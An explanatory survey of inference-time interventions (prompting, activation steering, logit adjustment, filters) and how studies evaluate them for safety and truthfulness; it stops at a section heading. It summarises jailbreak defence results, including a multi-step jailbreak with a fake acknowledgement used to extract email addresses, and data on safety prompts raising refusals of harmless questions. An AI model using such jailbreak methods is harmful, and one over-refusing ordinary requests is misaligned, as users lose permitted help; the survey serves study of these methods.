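# Evaluating inference-time interventions for the trustworthiness of language models

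## Background: how the interventions work and what trustworthiness covers

A large language model generates text one fragment at a time. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine which continuations are likely, and most operators leave them unchanged after release. An inference-time intervention changes the model's behaviour while it runs, without retraining it. The operator may add instructions to the prompt, edit the model's intermediate computations, shift the probabilities of the next fragment, or filter the model's inputs or outputs. Switching the intervention off restores the original behaviour.

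Inference-time interventions are attractive mostly for practical reasons. *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, lists changing safety policies, rules that differ between jurisdictions, and attackers who adapt as things that training cannot anticipate. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that retraining for each of these takes data and hardware that many operators lack. Of the 27 papers it surveyed, 22 aim to reduce unsafe answers or to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Few of the 27 closely examined what else the method changed.

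Researchers disagree about how much an intervention's side effects matter. Some measure the behaviour they set out to change, then check that the model has kept its general abilities. Others combine all the effects into one score and rank the methods by it. A third group prefers separate scores for several properties, because a single score can hide a serious loss in one property when others improve. Choosing between these approaches requires some knowledge of what each kind of intervention does inside a model.

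### The path of a request

Suppose a user asks, "How do I open a locked car without the key?" The user may be an owner who left the keys on the seat, or a thief. The operator's software joins the question to a system prompt, standing instructions that the user normally does not see, and splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers.

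The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in a small model such as LLaMA-7B. Every layer reads the running vector at each position, computes something from it and adds the result back. Engineers call this running vector the residual stream, and its values at a given layer are the activations, written h below. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, z. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum:

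p(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. Prompt changes act before the first layer, activation steering acts between layers, and logit adjustment acts after the last layer but before the software picks a token. External filters act on the user's message or the finished answer.

### Changing the prompt

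The simplest intervention is a system prompt that tells the model to be safe and accurate. Meta published one with Llama 2, and evaluators still use it as a reference point. Si and colleagues describe three more elaborate methods that recur in the comparisons.

SAGE asks the model to judge whether a request is safe before answering it, within a single turn. Its designers had noticed that a model can classify a request as unsafe and then answer it anyway. Goal Prioritization puts a short policy statement before the request, along with two demonstrations, one of a harmless question with a helpful reply and one of a harmful question with a refusal. It also asks for a brief safety check before the final output. Intention Analysis has the model write an analysis of what the user wants in one turn, then answer with that analysis in view in the next. If the user asks how to get into a locked car,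 the answer depends on whether the analysis describes a stranded owner or a burglar.

Anyone can read, audit and revise a prompt. But small changes in wording or an unbalanced set of examples can make its effect too strong or too weak.

### Steering the activations

Steering relies on the empirical assumption that a concept such as refusal corresponds, at least roughly, to a direction in the space of activations. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Weights to Activations* that the structure need not be exactly linear everywhere, as long as pushing along the direction has a predictable effect.

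To find the direction, the operator runs the model on examples that show the behaviour and on examples that show its opposite, averages the activations of each set at a chosen layer, and subtracts:

v = (mean of h over positive examples) − (mean of h over negative examples)

While the model generates, the software then replaces each activation:

h ← h + αv

The steering coefficient α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way.

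Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) is the standard version. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) builds the vector v from pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same question with two answer options, but one ends with the letter of the option that shows the behaviour and the other with the letter of its opposite. Because the prompts differ in a single token, subtracting their activations cancels most of what is unrelated to the behaviour. The method then adds v at one layer to every position after the user's prompt.

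On the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, the average probability of the answer that showed corrigibility (readiness to accept correction or change) rose from 0.57 to 0.83 with α = 1 and fell to 0.45 with α = −1. For sycophancy, subtracting the vector lowered the score from 0.63 to 0.56, but adding it also lowered the score, to 0.60. A positive α therefore does not guarantee more of the behaviour, so its effect has to be measured. Si and colleagues test CAA with a refusal vector and, separately, with a sycophancy vector to try to make answers more truthful.

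*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) describes another limit of CAA, which adds the same vector regardless of how much of the behaviour is already present. For example, if the activations for two prompts have components of 1 and 5 along the refusal direction, adding 2 gives 3 and 7. The gap between them remains, so the model may answer one prompt and refuse the other at the same α.

Ablation by projection works differently. With v̂ as the steering vector scaled to length one, the edit is

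h ← h − (v̂ · h)v̂

and it removes whatever lies along the direction, so both components become 0. For several directions at once, with an orthonormal basis in the columns of a matrix V, the same operation is multiplication by I − VVᵀ. An operator can also multiply the model's weight matrices by this projector once, in advance. A method called ProFS does so to remove toxic content, which puts it at the edge of the subject, since the change is then in place before the model runs.

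Spectral Editing of Activations (SEA) also uses projections. It uses demonstrations to estimate which components of the activations are associated with good answers and which with bad ones, then keeps the former and suppresses the latter. Si and colleagues test one version for truthfulness and another for bias. They compute the bias version from 1,000 pairs of examples in the training set of BBQ and measure bias on the same benchmark, so the test questions resemble the examples used to compute the edit.

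An operator may not want to steer every request. Conditional steering adds the vector only when the input meets a condition, such as activations that suggest a harmful request, and otherwise leaves α at zero. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) describes one such method, called CAST. How the model responds to the locked-out driver then depends on the quality of the condition as well as on the vector.

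Vectors can also come from other methods. Ostermann and colleagues distinguish difference-based steering, which includes CAA, from methods that learn the edit by optimisation while the model's weights stay frozen, and from methods that use sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that break activations into many features, in the hope that people can interpret each one.

The phrase "inference-time intervention" began as the name of a single steering method. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained small classifiers on the outputs of individual attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. They selected the heads whose classifiers best separated true answers from false ones and shifted those heads' outputs in the truthful direction at every token. They expected this to work because, in LLaMA-7B, a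 classifier trained on the activations was about 40 percentage points more accurate at identifying the truth than the model was at answering. Later authors use the phrase for all the families of intervention.

### Adjusting the logits

Contrastive decoding leaves the activations alone and changes the scores from which the software picks the next token. It needs a second set of logits, z_ref, that leans towards the unwanted behaviour, and subtracts it:

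z̃ = z − λ · z_ref

Tokens that score well only in the reference lose ground. The weight λ sets how much.

DoLa takes its reference from an earlier layer of the same model. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) observed that a model's predictions for names and dates keep changing up to the last layers, whereas its predictions for easy words settle early. In its example about the capital of Washington State, "Seattle" has a similar probability at every layer, while "Olympia" becomes more probable only in the higher ones. DoLa computes a next-token distribution from the final layer and another from an earlier layer, then scores each token by the logarithm of the ratio of its final-layer probability to its earlier-layer probability. Because a log-probability differs from a logit only by a constant shared by all tokens, this is the formula above with λ = 1. At each generation step, the method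 selects the earlier layer from a set of candidates, choosing the one whose distribution differs most from the final layer's.

In an invented example, "Seattle" has probability 0.40 at the early layer and 0.42 at the final layer, while "Olympia" rises from 0.05 to 0.36. Ordinary decoding ranks "Seattle" higher. DoLa ranks "Olympia" higher because the log-ratio of its final to early probability is about 1.97, compared with 0.05 for "Seattle". A nonsense token that rose from one in ten million to one in a hundred thousand would have an even higher log-ratio, 4.6, so DoLa discards every token whose final probability is below a tenth of the most likely token's.

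ROSE gets its reference from a second prompt. Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *ROSE Doesn't Do That*, ran each query once under a system prompt that asks for safe behaviour and once under a "reverse" prompt that asks for the opposite, then subtracted a multiple of the second set of logits from the first. For the reverse prompt, they tried random words, then the original prompt with its key words swapped for opposites, then a fluent rewrite, which generally did best. The method takes two computations per token instead of one. For the question about the car, the reverse prompt makes a compliant first word very likely. Subtraction lowers that word's score, so the model may refuse, even if the person asking owns the car.

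### Filtering from outside

An external filter, or guardrail, inspects the user's message before the model receives it, or the model's answer before the user receives it. It can block the text, cut parts out or ask for a new attempt, but it does not change the model's computation. *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* sorts filters by detection method. Rule-based filters match keywords or patterns, which makes them fast and transparent but easy to evade with new wording. Others use a small classifier, such as the toxicity detector Perspective API, or a second language model, such as Llama Guard, which sorts text into categories of unsafe content. Hybrid filters combine several of these methods. A classifier usually returns a score, and the operator has to choose the threshold for blocking.

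Si and colleagues exclude every method that trains any component by gradient descent, even a component outside the model, so their study leaves out learned guardrails. The line between guardrails and prompting is blurry, though, because their prompting category includes a scheme in which a verifier labels the model's draft safe or harmful. To the user, that scheme is an output filter.

### What access each family needs

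| Family | Where it acts | Access needed | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt change | Text entering the model | An ordinary API | Safety system prompt, SAGE, Goal Prioritization, Intention Analysis |
| Activation steering | Between layers, or at attention heads | Reading and writing hidden states | CAA, SEA, conditional steering |
| Logit adjustment | Before each token is chosen | Logits at every step; for DoLa, early layers too | DoLa, ROSE |
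| External filter | User's message or finished answer | An ordinary API | Keyword rules, Perspective API, Llama Guard |

The sources disagree about the third row, decoding methods. *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* classifies them as black-box controls, which work on models available only through an API, while Si and colleagues restrict them to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Si and colleagues' classification fits the two methods in the table better. At each step, ROSE needs scores for the whole vocabulary under two prompts, which an API that returns only finished text does not supply. DoLa needs the states of intermediate layers, which requires access to the model's internals.

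Experiments that compare all the families therefore have to use open-weight models. The models in Si and colleagues' study date from 2023 and 2024 and have between 7 and 70 billion parameters.

### What trustworthiness covers

In this literature, trustworthiness mostly refers to four properties. Safety means avoiding harmful output, including under deliberate misuse such as jailbreaks. Truthfulness, which some papers call factuality, means avoiding false or unsupported statements. Fairness means not systematically disadvantaging individuals or groups, and privacy means neither leaking training data nor exposing what users tell the model.

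The dimensions of trustworthiness overlap. *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* includes "biased" output under safety but also lists fairness separately, so a slur about a group could count against either. Truthfulness can also conflict with helpfulness, since a model that answers "I have no comment" to every question never says anything false but doesn't help the user.

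Coverage is also uneven. Si and colleagues measure safety, truthfulness and bias but not privacy, and the preprint finds little work on filters built specifically for privacy. The evidence it cites on steering is mixed. In one study steering suppressed the verbatim recall of memorised text, but in another, steering a few attention heads made models disclose sensitive attributes that they would otherwise have withheld.

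Six tests come up again and again. The scoring given here is that of Si and colleagues unless another source is named.

- HarmBench requests harmful or policy-violating help, and the score is the share of requests that the model refuses.
- XSTest, in the part that measures over-refusal, asks harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, and the score is the share refused, so lower is better.
- TruthfulQA asks 817 questions that play on common misconceptions, and the multiple-choice score records either how often the model ranks a true answer first (MC1) or how much of its probability goes to true answers (MC2).
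- BBQ asks questions about people from protected groups in contexts where a stereotype could sway the answer, and the score is accuracy.
- MMLU sets multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects, again scored by accuracy.
- MT-Bench gives open-ended tasks, and a judge model (a language model that grades another's answers) rates each reply from 1 to 10.

Papers that use the same benchmark may use it in different ways. Zhong and colleagues tested safety with XSTest's unsafe prompts, whereas Si and colleagues used its harmless ones. Panickssery and colleagues rewrote MMLU as two-option questions and reported the average probability of the right answer, which should not be compared with accuracy. TruthfulQA has a second track in which the model writes its own answer. There, Li and colleagues multiply a truth score by an informativeness score, so that a model can't score well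 by always declining to comment. They also warn that the benchmark covers one aspect of truth, the avoidance of common misconceptions.

### The difference from the baseline

Whatever the test, the basic measurement is a subtraction. The evaluator runs the same n prompts through the model with the intervention and through the baseline, which is the same model without it, scores both sets of answers with a function s, and averages the differences:

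Δ = (1/n) Σ_i [s(with intervention, x_i) − s(baseline, x_i)]

In the results of Si and colleagues, the Llama 2 safety prompt raises Mistral-7B's refusal rate on HarmBench from 0.675 to 0.900, or 45 more refusals in a sample of 200 prompts. It also raises the refusal rate on XSTest from 0.090 to 0.230, or 28 more harmless questions refused out of 200. BBQ accuracy drops from 0.867 to 0.768 and the MT-Bench rating from 8.18 to 7.84, while TruthfulQA improves slightly. This one paragraph of instructions changes every score, and whether it makes the model more trustworthy depends on which changes one counts.

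The baseline also limits what a difference in scores can show. Llama 2 7B already refuses 98.5% of the HarmBench sample without an intervention, so an intervention could add at most three refusals. Its MMLU accuracy in the same study is 0.237, about what guessing among four options would give, so it has almost no room to fall. An intervention could seriously damage the model's knowledge with almost no change in its MMLU score.

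ROSE includes its own safety prompt, but Si and colleagues compare it with a model that has none. Its gain of 0.150 on HarmBench with Mistral-7B therefore combines the effects of the prompt and the subtraction. The Llama 2 prompt alone produced a larger gain. To isolate the effect of the subtraction, an evaluator has to compare ROSE with ordinary decoding under the same safety prompt, as Zhong and colleagues did in their head-to-head tests.

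## The view that a target score and a capability check are enough

The simplest evaluation uses only two of these differences. The change in the target behaviour should be large, and the change on some test of general ability should be close to zero. Papers usually adopt this design without arguing for it at length, but there is a good case for it.

Operators usually turn to an intervention to fix one particular fault, such as a model repeating myths or giving in to jailbreaks, and a test for that fault shows whether the method works. The intervention might also change other behaviours, but there are too many to test them all. Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, tested their prompt defence on twelve standard language benchmarks and still conceded that it is hard to assess the effect on every type of user query. A broad benchmark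 is a reasonable substitute for testing everything, because an edit that damages a model's language or memory in general should lower its score on a test as broad as MMLU.

Checks of this kind do detect damage. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) compares steering the medical model AntAngelMed-100B on every input with steering it only on inputs that appear to carry a medical risk. The model scored lower with always-on steering than with selective steering on all six capability benchmarks, most noticeably on competition mathematics and on Arena-Hard-v2, a set of open-ended prompts. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tests a method that limits how far activations can move along a chosen direction, and reports harmful answers to jailbreaks alongside an average over four capability benchmarks. These two measures were enough to reject one alternative direction, which reduced capability more and prevented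 fewer harmful answers.

The tests also take little time and compute. Panickssery and colleagues make a steering vector in less than five minutes on one GPU, and their check on MMLU uses 570 questions. If every new vector needed weeks of testing, operators would lose much of the speed that draws them to these methods.

A later team can rerun both tests on an older method, as *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization* (2023) did with the reminder of Xie and colleagues. The paper measured the attack success rate, the share of adversarial harmful prompts that the system answers. On the June 2023 version of ChatGPT, the rate was 66.4% without a defence, 28.1% with the reminder and 3.6% with Goal Prioritization. On the January 2024 version, the figures were 52.1%, 20.2% and 3.6%, so the ranking was the same on both versions.

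Finally, an operator can switch a bad intervention off. Ostermann and colleagues note that researchers rarely test for this because methods that leave the weights alone can obviously be switched off. Si and colleagues add that quick rollback lets an operator try a method on part of the traffic and compare the results. This advantage over retraining justifies releasing an intervention on less evidence. But somebody has to notice the fault first, and if it lies in a behaviour that nobody measures, the intervention may stay on for a long time.

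### The original evaluation of Inference-Time Intervention

The 2023 method that gave the field its name is a good example of the design. Li and colleagues rearranged TruthfulQA into 5,918 question-answer pairs, each labeled true or false. They ran the pairs through LLaMA-7B, recorded the output of every attention head at the last token, and trained one linear classifier per head on four fifths of the pairs. They then measured each classifier's accuracy on the remaining fifth. Many did no better than chance, but the best, for the 18th head in the 14th layer, reached 83.3%.

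They edited only the K most accurate heads. With o as the output of one of these, the edit is

o ← o + ασθ

where θ is the direction from the average false activation to the average true one, and σ is the standard deviation of the activations along that direction. Here α counts standard deviations, so its values are not comparable with CAA's coefficients. As the intervention grew stronger, the main score, truth times informativeness, rose and then fell, since a harder push also makes the model reply "I have no comment" more often. Li and colleagues settled on 48 heads and α = 15.

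They tried the method on LLaMA-7B and on Alpaca and Vicuna, two versions of it that others had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Each cell gives the baseline score, then the score with the intervention.

| Model | Truth × informativeness (%) | Truth alone (%) | Cross-entropy on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5 → 43.5 | 31.6 → 49.1 | 2.16 → 2.48 |
| Alpaca | 32.5 → 65.1 | 32.7 → 66.6 | 2.56 → 2.92 |
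| Vicuna | 51.5 → 74.0 | 55.6 → 88.6 | 2.63 → 3.36 |

The directions came from 5% of the questions for LLaMA-7B and from half of them for the other two models, so the rows are not strictly comparable. The gains are still large, and a control supports them. A push of 20 standard deviations in random directions raised LLaMA-7B's main score only from 30.5 to 31.2. Individual answers also improved. When the question was what happens if you smash a mirror, the unedited model's answer was seven years of bad luck, and the edited model's answer was that the pieces will break.

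Some of the same results are less favorable to the intervention. Few-shot prompting, which puts example questions and answers from the benchmark into the prompt, scored 49.5 on LLaMA-7B, compared with 43.5 for the intervention and 51.4 for the two together. On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice track, the intervention raised LLaMA-7B's score only from 25.7% to 25.9%. Dividing the first column of the table by the second gives the informativeness score, which fell from about 93% to 84% for Vicuna but stayed near 98% for Alpaca. Alpaca's gain therefore owes little to declining to answer, while some of Vicuna's came from giving less informative answers.

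Li and colleagues also tested the method on benchmarks other than TruthfulQA, with the directions and settings unchanged. LLaMA-7B's score rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, which consists of real Google queries, from 89.6% to 91.1% on the quiz questions of TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU. They offered these results as evidence that truthfulness carries over to other data, but the results serve equally well as a capability check, which the method passed.

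Cross-entropy, the last column of the table, measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and it got worse after the edit. If the logarithms are natural, as is standard, the probability that LLaMA-7B typically gave to the actual next token fell from about 11.5% to 8.4%. For Vicuna, which had the highest truthfulness score, it fell by half, but Li and colleagues report the three extra benchmarks only for LLaMA-7B. An evaluator who looked only at MMLU would have concluded that the edit did no harm. Li and colleagues did not claim this, and they write in their appendix that a shift along any direction will inevitably distort other information in the activations.

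### A steering vector and a reminder

Panickssery and colleagues evaluated CAA in much the same way. They scored each of seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and hallucination, on 50 multiple-choice questions they had not used to build the vector, and had GPT-4 rate free-form answers from 1 to 10. They used the same 50 questions to find the best layer, which probably makes the effect look slightly larger than it is. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tests the same seven behaviours on four models, with separate questions for building the vector, choosing the setting and final testing. It also uses three capability benchmarks instead of one, with 1,500 MMLU questions in the final test.

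For the capability check, Panickssery and colleagues added and subtracted each vector in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. The average probability of the right MMLU answer was 0.63 at baseline and ranged from 0.57 to 0.65 with the vectors applied. They concluded that CAA does not significantly affect performance, which is a little generous. With two answer options, guessing would give about 0.50, so a drop from 0.63 to 0.57 removes nearly half of the model's margin over guessing. The lowest scores, 0.57 and 0.58, came from subtracting the hallucination and sycophancy vectors, as an operator would want to do.

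Xie and colleagues' Self-Reminder defence places the user's message between two sentences instructing ChatGPT to be responsible and avoid harmful or misleading content. They combined 58 jailbreak prompts with 10 malicious instructions to make 580 test cases. Self-Reminder reduced the attack success rate from 67.2% to 19.3% on ChatGPT and from 20.0% to 4.7% on GPT-4. On Vicuna, which was trained with little emphasis on safety, the rate fell only from 86.7% to 69.6%.

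Xie and colleagues' twelve capability benchmarks cover grammar, sentiment, paraphrase, summarisation, translation and question answering, and most scores moved by less than two points. The biggest loss, from 72.9% to 69.0%, was on MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They suggest that the reminder makes ChatGPT reason more and choose the cautious "neutral" option more often. If so, the same caution might lead it to refuse harmless requests, which none of the benchmarks would detect. They had little chance to run a standard test for such over-refusal, because researchers only began to study it in late 2023.

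### How common the practice is

The 27 papers in the census by Si and colleagues all appeared after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The target column of their table marks 23 as aimed at safety or jailbreaks, one more than their text counts. A count of the table's other columns shows what the papers measured besides the target:

| What the paper reports | Papers out of 27 |
|---|---|
| At least one test of general ability | 24 |
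| Adversarial attacks | 11 |
| Time or memory cost | 8 |
| Over-refusal | 5 |
| Bias | 2 |

Nearly all papers include a capability check, but most safety papers don't test for the side effect that a safety method is most likely to have. Few papers report how much compute their method uses, which is odd because low compute use is one of the main arguments for these methods.

The census also weakens the claim that results are comparable across papers. MMLU, the most popular test of general ability, appears in only 10 of the 27 papers. TruthfulQA appears in 9 and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, in 8. Many authors write their own test sets. In practice, a later team can compare its method with an earlier one only by rerunning the earlier method, as the Goal Prioritization paper did.

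Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, look only at steering. To study specificity, the degree to which an intervention changes only its target behaviour, they tabulate twelve earlier methods and benchmarks. Eight check general ability in some form, but the table credits five of these only with checking coherence, meaning that the text stays fluent. It slightly understates the testing by Li and colleagues, whom it lists under coherence although they also ran MMLU. The remaining four of the twelve have no general check, so they do not meet even the two-score standard.

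Goyal and Daumé also checked whether the twelve works test closely related behaviour. For a method that aims to reduce over-refusal, for example, this would be refusing requests that really are harmful. One work tests related behaviour and another does so in part. None tests whether that behaviour holds when the inputs change, as in a jailbreak. In Goyal and Daumé's own experiments, the steered models still refused plain harmful requests but became easier to jailbreak, which suggests that this omission matters.

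The two surveys share some papers, including CAA, so their counts are not independent. But newer work follows the same pattern. *PERSONA* (2026), which steers a model's personality, tests for side effects with MMLU and TruthfulQA and finds that scores hold steady or rise slightly.

### What the two scores assume

A target score and a capability check are enough only if the target score measures the target, which even standard tests don't guarantee. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Alex Turner (TurnTrout) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA without seeing the questions. Evans, Chua and Lin released a replacement in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025). This flaw does not affect the main result of Li and colleagues, which comes from written answers. On multiple-choice questions, CAA's refusal vector moved the 13-billion-parameter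 model's refusal score between 0.56 and 0.86, but GPT-4's ratings of free-form answers from the 7-billion-parameter model stayed between 4.60 and 4.62 whichever way the vector pointed. The comparison is loose because the models differ in size, but a reader who saw only the multiple-choice result would expect much more control over refusal than the free-form answers show.

The view also assumes that serious side effects would lower a general benchmark score. This is plausible for broad damage but much less so for changes in refusal. MMLU contains no harmful requests, so a model could stop refusing them entirely without its score falling. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) found that directions for personality traits may overlap with refusal. In its experiments, the overlap mostly made models safer, but a sycophancy vector on Llama was an exception. The paper recommends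 using several safety benchmarks alongside the target and capability scores.

A capability check can also miss the effects of steering when a method steers selectively. The selective version in the SingProbe report scores exactly the same as the unsteered model on five of the six benchmarks, because it never activated on their questions. *PERSONA*'s method likewise set steering strengths near zero on MMLU. These are good results for the part of each method that decides when to steer, but they give almost no information about how steering affects the model's abilities when it is on.

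The test prompts also have to resemble the ones the system will meet in use. Besides jailbreaks from a public website, Xie and colleagues tried attacks meant to extract email addresses. They tested addresses from the most frequent domain, which made up half the sample, separately from the rest. With a single jailbreak prompt, the reminder cut the rate at which ChatGPT revealed a frequent-domain address from 62.6% to 21.0%. When the attacker spread the jailbreak over several steps and included a fake acknowledgement from ChatGPT, the rate only fell from 93.2% to 80.0%. The model and the reminder were the same in both tests, so an evaluator who had tried only the single prompt would have greatly overestimated the protection against the multi-step attack.

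## The view that one combined score should rank the methods

A target score and a capability check leave the reader to decide how much capability to give up for a gain in the target behaviour. An operator who has to choose one method can't avoid that decision. A combined score settles it in advance by applying the same rule to every method.

Large tables also make selective reading easy. Suppose five equally good methods differ only by chance on ten unrelated tests. Each method has about an 89% chance of coming first on at least one test, and its designers can then present that test as the main result.

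A combined score can also show when a method reaches its target by ruining the text. A strong enough vector for the Golden Gate Bridge may make a model repeat the bridge's name whatever the question, and the model would still get a perfect score on a test that only checked for mentions of the bridge. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) reports a combined score alongside a classifier's results for this reason. The paper steers answers towards the levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a scale of thinking skills that teachers use, and treats the combined score as the stricter test.

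Even researchers who prefer separate scores need something to maximise when they tune a method. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, don't include the combined score among the 15 metrics they report, but they use it to pick one steering strength per method for some tests.

### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) used a combined score to compare twelve methods in *AxBench*. They steered two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, at two layers each, using 500 concepts for each layer. The concepts came from published labels for sparse autoencoder features and include rental services and equipment, C++ syntax, and biographical information about a person. About two thirds concern ordinary text, and the rest concern code or mathematics.

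For each concept, the model answered ten open-ended instructions from the AlpacaEval set. With the steering methods, it answered them at each of 14 strengths. Five of the instructions were used to choose the best strength, and the other five were used to calculate the score.

A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, gave each answer three separate ratings of 0, 1 or 2:

- The concept rating (c) records how well the answer incorporates the concept.
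- The instruction rating (i) records whether the answer is on the topic of the instruction.
- The fluency rating (f) records whether the text reads naturally.

Wu and colleagues had tried a single prompt for everything, but the judge usually overlooked a missing concept if the answer followed the instruction. They added fluency because a model could otherwise score well with fragments of relevant words. The overall score of an answer is the harmonic mean of the three ratings,

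S = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

and it is zero if any rating is zero.

In one of their examples, the larger model explains natural selection while being steered towards "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences". When steered with a prompt, the model compared natural selection to an artist chiselling a sculpture. The judge rated this answer 1, 2 and 2, which gives a combined score (the harmonic mean) of 1.5. When steered with a sparse autoencoder feature, the model wrote that natural selection "was a resounding success" and praised the attendees. The judge rated that answer 1, 1 and 2, which gives a combined score of 1.2.

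The table shows the average scores of seven methods, out of a possible 2.

| Method | What it does | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Puts an instruction about the concept before the question | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | Trains a small edit to the activations at several layers | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts only) | Retrains all the weights | 0.68 | not run |
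| LoRA | Trains small additions to the weights | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction both to detect the concept and to steer | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| DiffMean | Adds a difference of average activations, much as CAA does | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Adds the direction of one feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Across all four settings, prompting averaged 0.894, ReFT-r1 0.543, DiffMean 0.239 and the sparse autoencoder 0.165. The other five methods, which all edit activations, averaged between 0.026 and 0.157. Wu and colleagues concluded that steering through a model's internal representations is still far behind simple prompting and fine-tuning.

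That conclusion depends partly on how LoReFT is classified. Wu and colleagues count it as fine-tuning, but it edits activations without changing the model's weights, and Yang and colleagues count it as activation steering. If it is activation steering, the best activation method ties with prompting on the smaller model, and prompting clearly leads only on the larger one.

The prompts were also better than a typical operator's first attempt. GPT-4o-mini wrote one for each concept and was instructed to make the model mention the concept even where it seemed out of context. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, remark that the comparison can seem unfair, since developers train these models to follow instructions. This concern matters to someone studying how models represent concepts, but much less to an operator, who can use whatever works.

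### What the harmonic mean does to the ratings

If one answer has ratings of 2, 1 and 1 and another has 2, 2 and 0, both have an arithmetic mean of 1.33. Their harmonic means are 1.2 and 0, so perfect scores on two ratings can't make up for failure on the third.

A geometric mean, the cube root of the product, also gives zero to the second answer. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (Becker, Chu and Lao, 2026) mistakenly describes the AxBench score, which is a harmonic mean, as a geometric mean. If the ratings are the same, the choice of formula changes any answer's score by less than 0.1. With ratings of 0, 1 and 2, the only harmonic means above zero are 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2, and the matching geometric means are 1, 1.26, 1.59 and 2.

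No answer can score between 0 and 1, so DiffMean's average of 0.239 implies that at least 76% of its answers scored zero. For the sparse autoencoder, the share is at least 83%. These methods therefore differ from prompting mainly in how often they fail completely on some rating.

The average does not show which rating the outputs failed. A vector too weak to have any effect scores zero because the concept is missing, and a vector strong enough to turn the text into gibberish also scores zero. These are very different failures for a safety intervention, because the weak vector leaves the operator with the original model and the strong one makes the model unusable. Wu and colleagues also plot the concept and instruction ratings separately as the strength increases. The instruction rating falls steadily for every method, which the combined score alone does not show.

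For some concepts, the ratings also conflict, because successful steering lowers the fluency score. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) describes a study in which people rated outputs on the three AxBench scales. The study excluded concepts such as punctuation marks, because text successfully steered towards punctuation looks the same as broken text.

### Whether the ranking has held

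In May 2026, two papers challenged parts of the AxBench ranking. Jørgensen and Hansen argued that AxBench had underrated sparse autoencoders because their features were poorly labelled. They relabelled features by matching them to the tags users put on Stack Exchange posts, and kept the 50 best matches after filtering. On several forums, the autoencoders' steering scores then roughly matched LoRA's in AxBench. They were still below prompting, whose score also rose with the new labels, possibly because the labels were simpler. Changing the concepts can apparently raise every method's score, so scores from different concept lists are not comparable even when the formula is the same.

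The other challenge was to prompting itself. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured how a steering prompt changes a model's activations and found strong changes at some tokens and almost none at others. Standard steering adds the same vector everywhere. They therefore trained a small function to set the strength at each token:

h ← h + α · λ(h) · v

The new factor, λ(h), is a number computed from the activation, and it can be zero. The method trains on answers that the model gave under a steering prompt, and it can discard those where the prompt did not work. Heyman and Vandeputte report that it compares favourably with prompting on AxBench. An activation method can therefore match or beat prompting on this score, although this one learned from prompted answers.

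In October 2026, Yang and colleagues tested 23 methods, including two versions of this one, on the same two Gemma models. They acknowledge that some activation methods beat prompting on existing benchmarks. But when they counted side effects on knowledge, mathematics, bias, jailbreaks and other behaviours, no activation method had a stronger effect than their main prompting baseline without greater side effects overall. The version of this method that edits every layer raised the 9-billion-parameter model's concept rating by 1.30 points, with an average normalised loss of 0.12 on the other measures.

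These results are compatible because activation methods have caught up with prompting on the three AxBench ratings, while prompting keeps its advantage when the comparison includes more side effects. But the evidence is narrower than you would expect from the number of methods, since Yang and colleagues used the same models and judge as AxBench, and the same kind of concepts.

### What the three ratings leave out

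Goyal and Daumé object that AxBench does not clearly define or measure specificity. Its concepts are things to mention, like a landmark, and its prompts ask for them even where they make no sense. A method that puts the concept into every answer succeeds on AxBench. Safety behaviours, however, are usually conditional. A model should refuse a request for a bomb recipe but answer a question about a stage prop, so a method that made it refuse every request would fail.

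The ratings also don't measure whether an answer is true. Wu and colleagues told the judge to assess only whether the text is on topic, regardless of how informative it is. A false account of natural selection could earn the full 2 points if it was fluent, relevant and included the concept.

Harm on prompts outside the test set cannot affect the score either. AxBench takes its prompts from AlpacaEval, which consists of general instructions, so an evaluator who used only AxBench would miss the weaker resistance to jailbreaks that Goyal and Daumé found in steered models. A combined score that counted side effects on more behaviours would still cover only those that somebody has tested.

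### Scores from prompts that respond to steering

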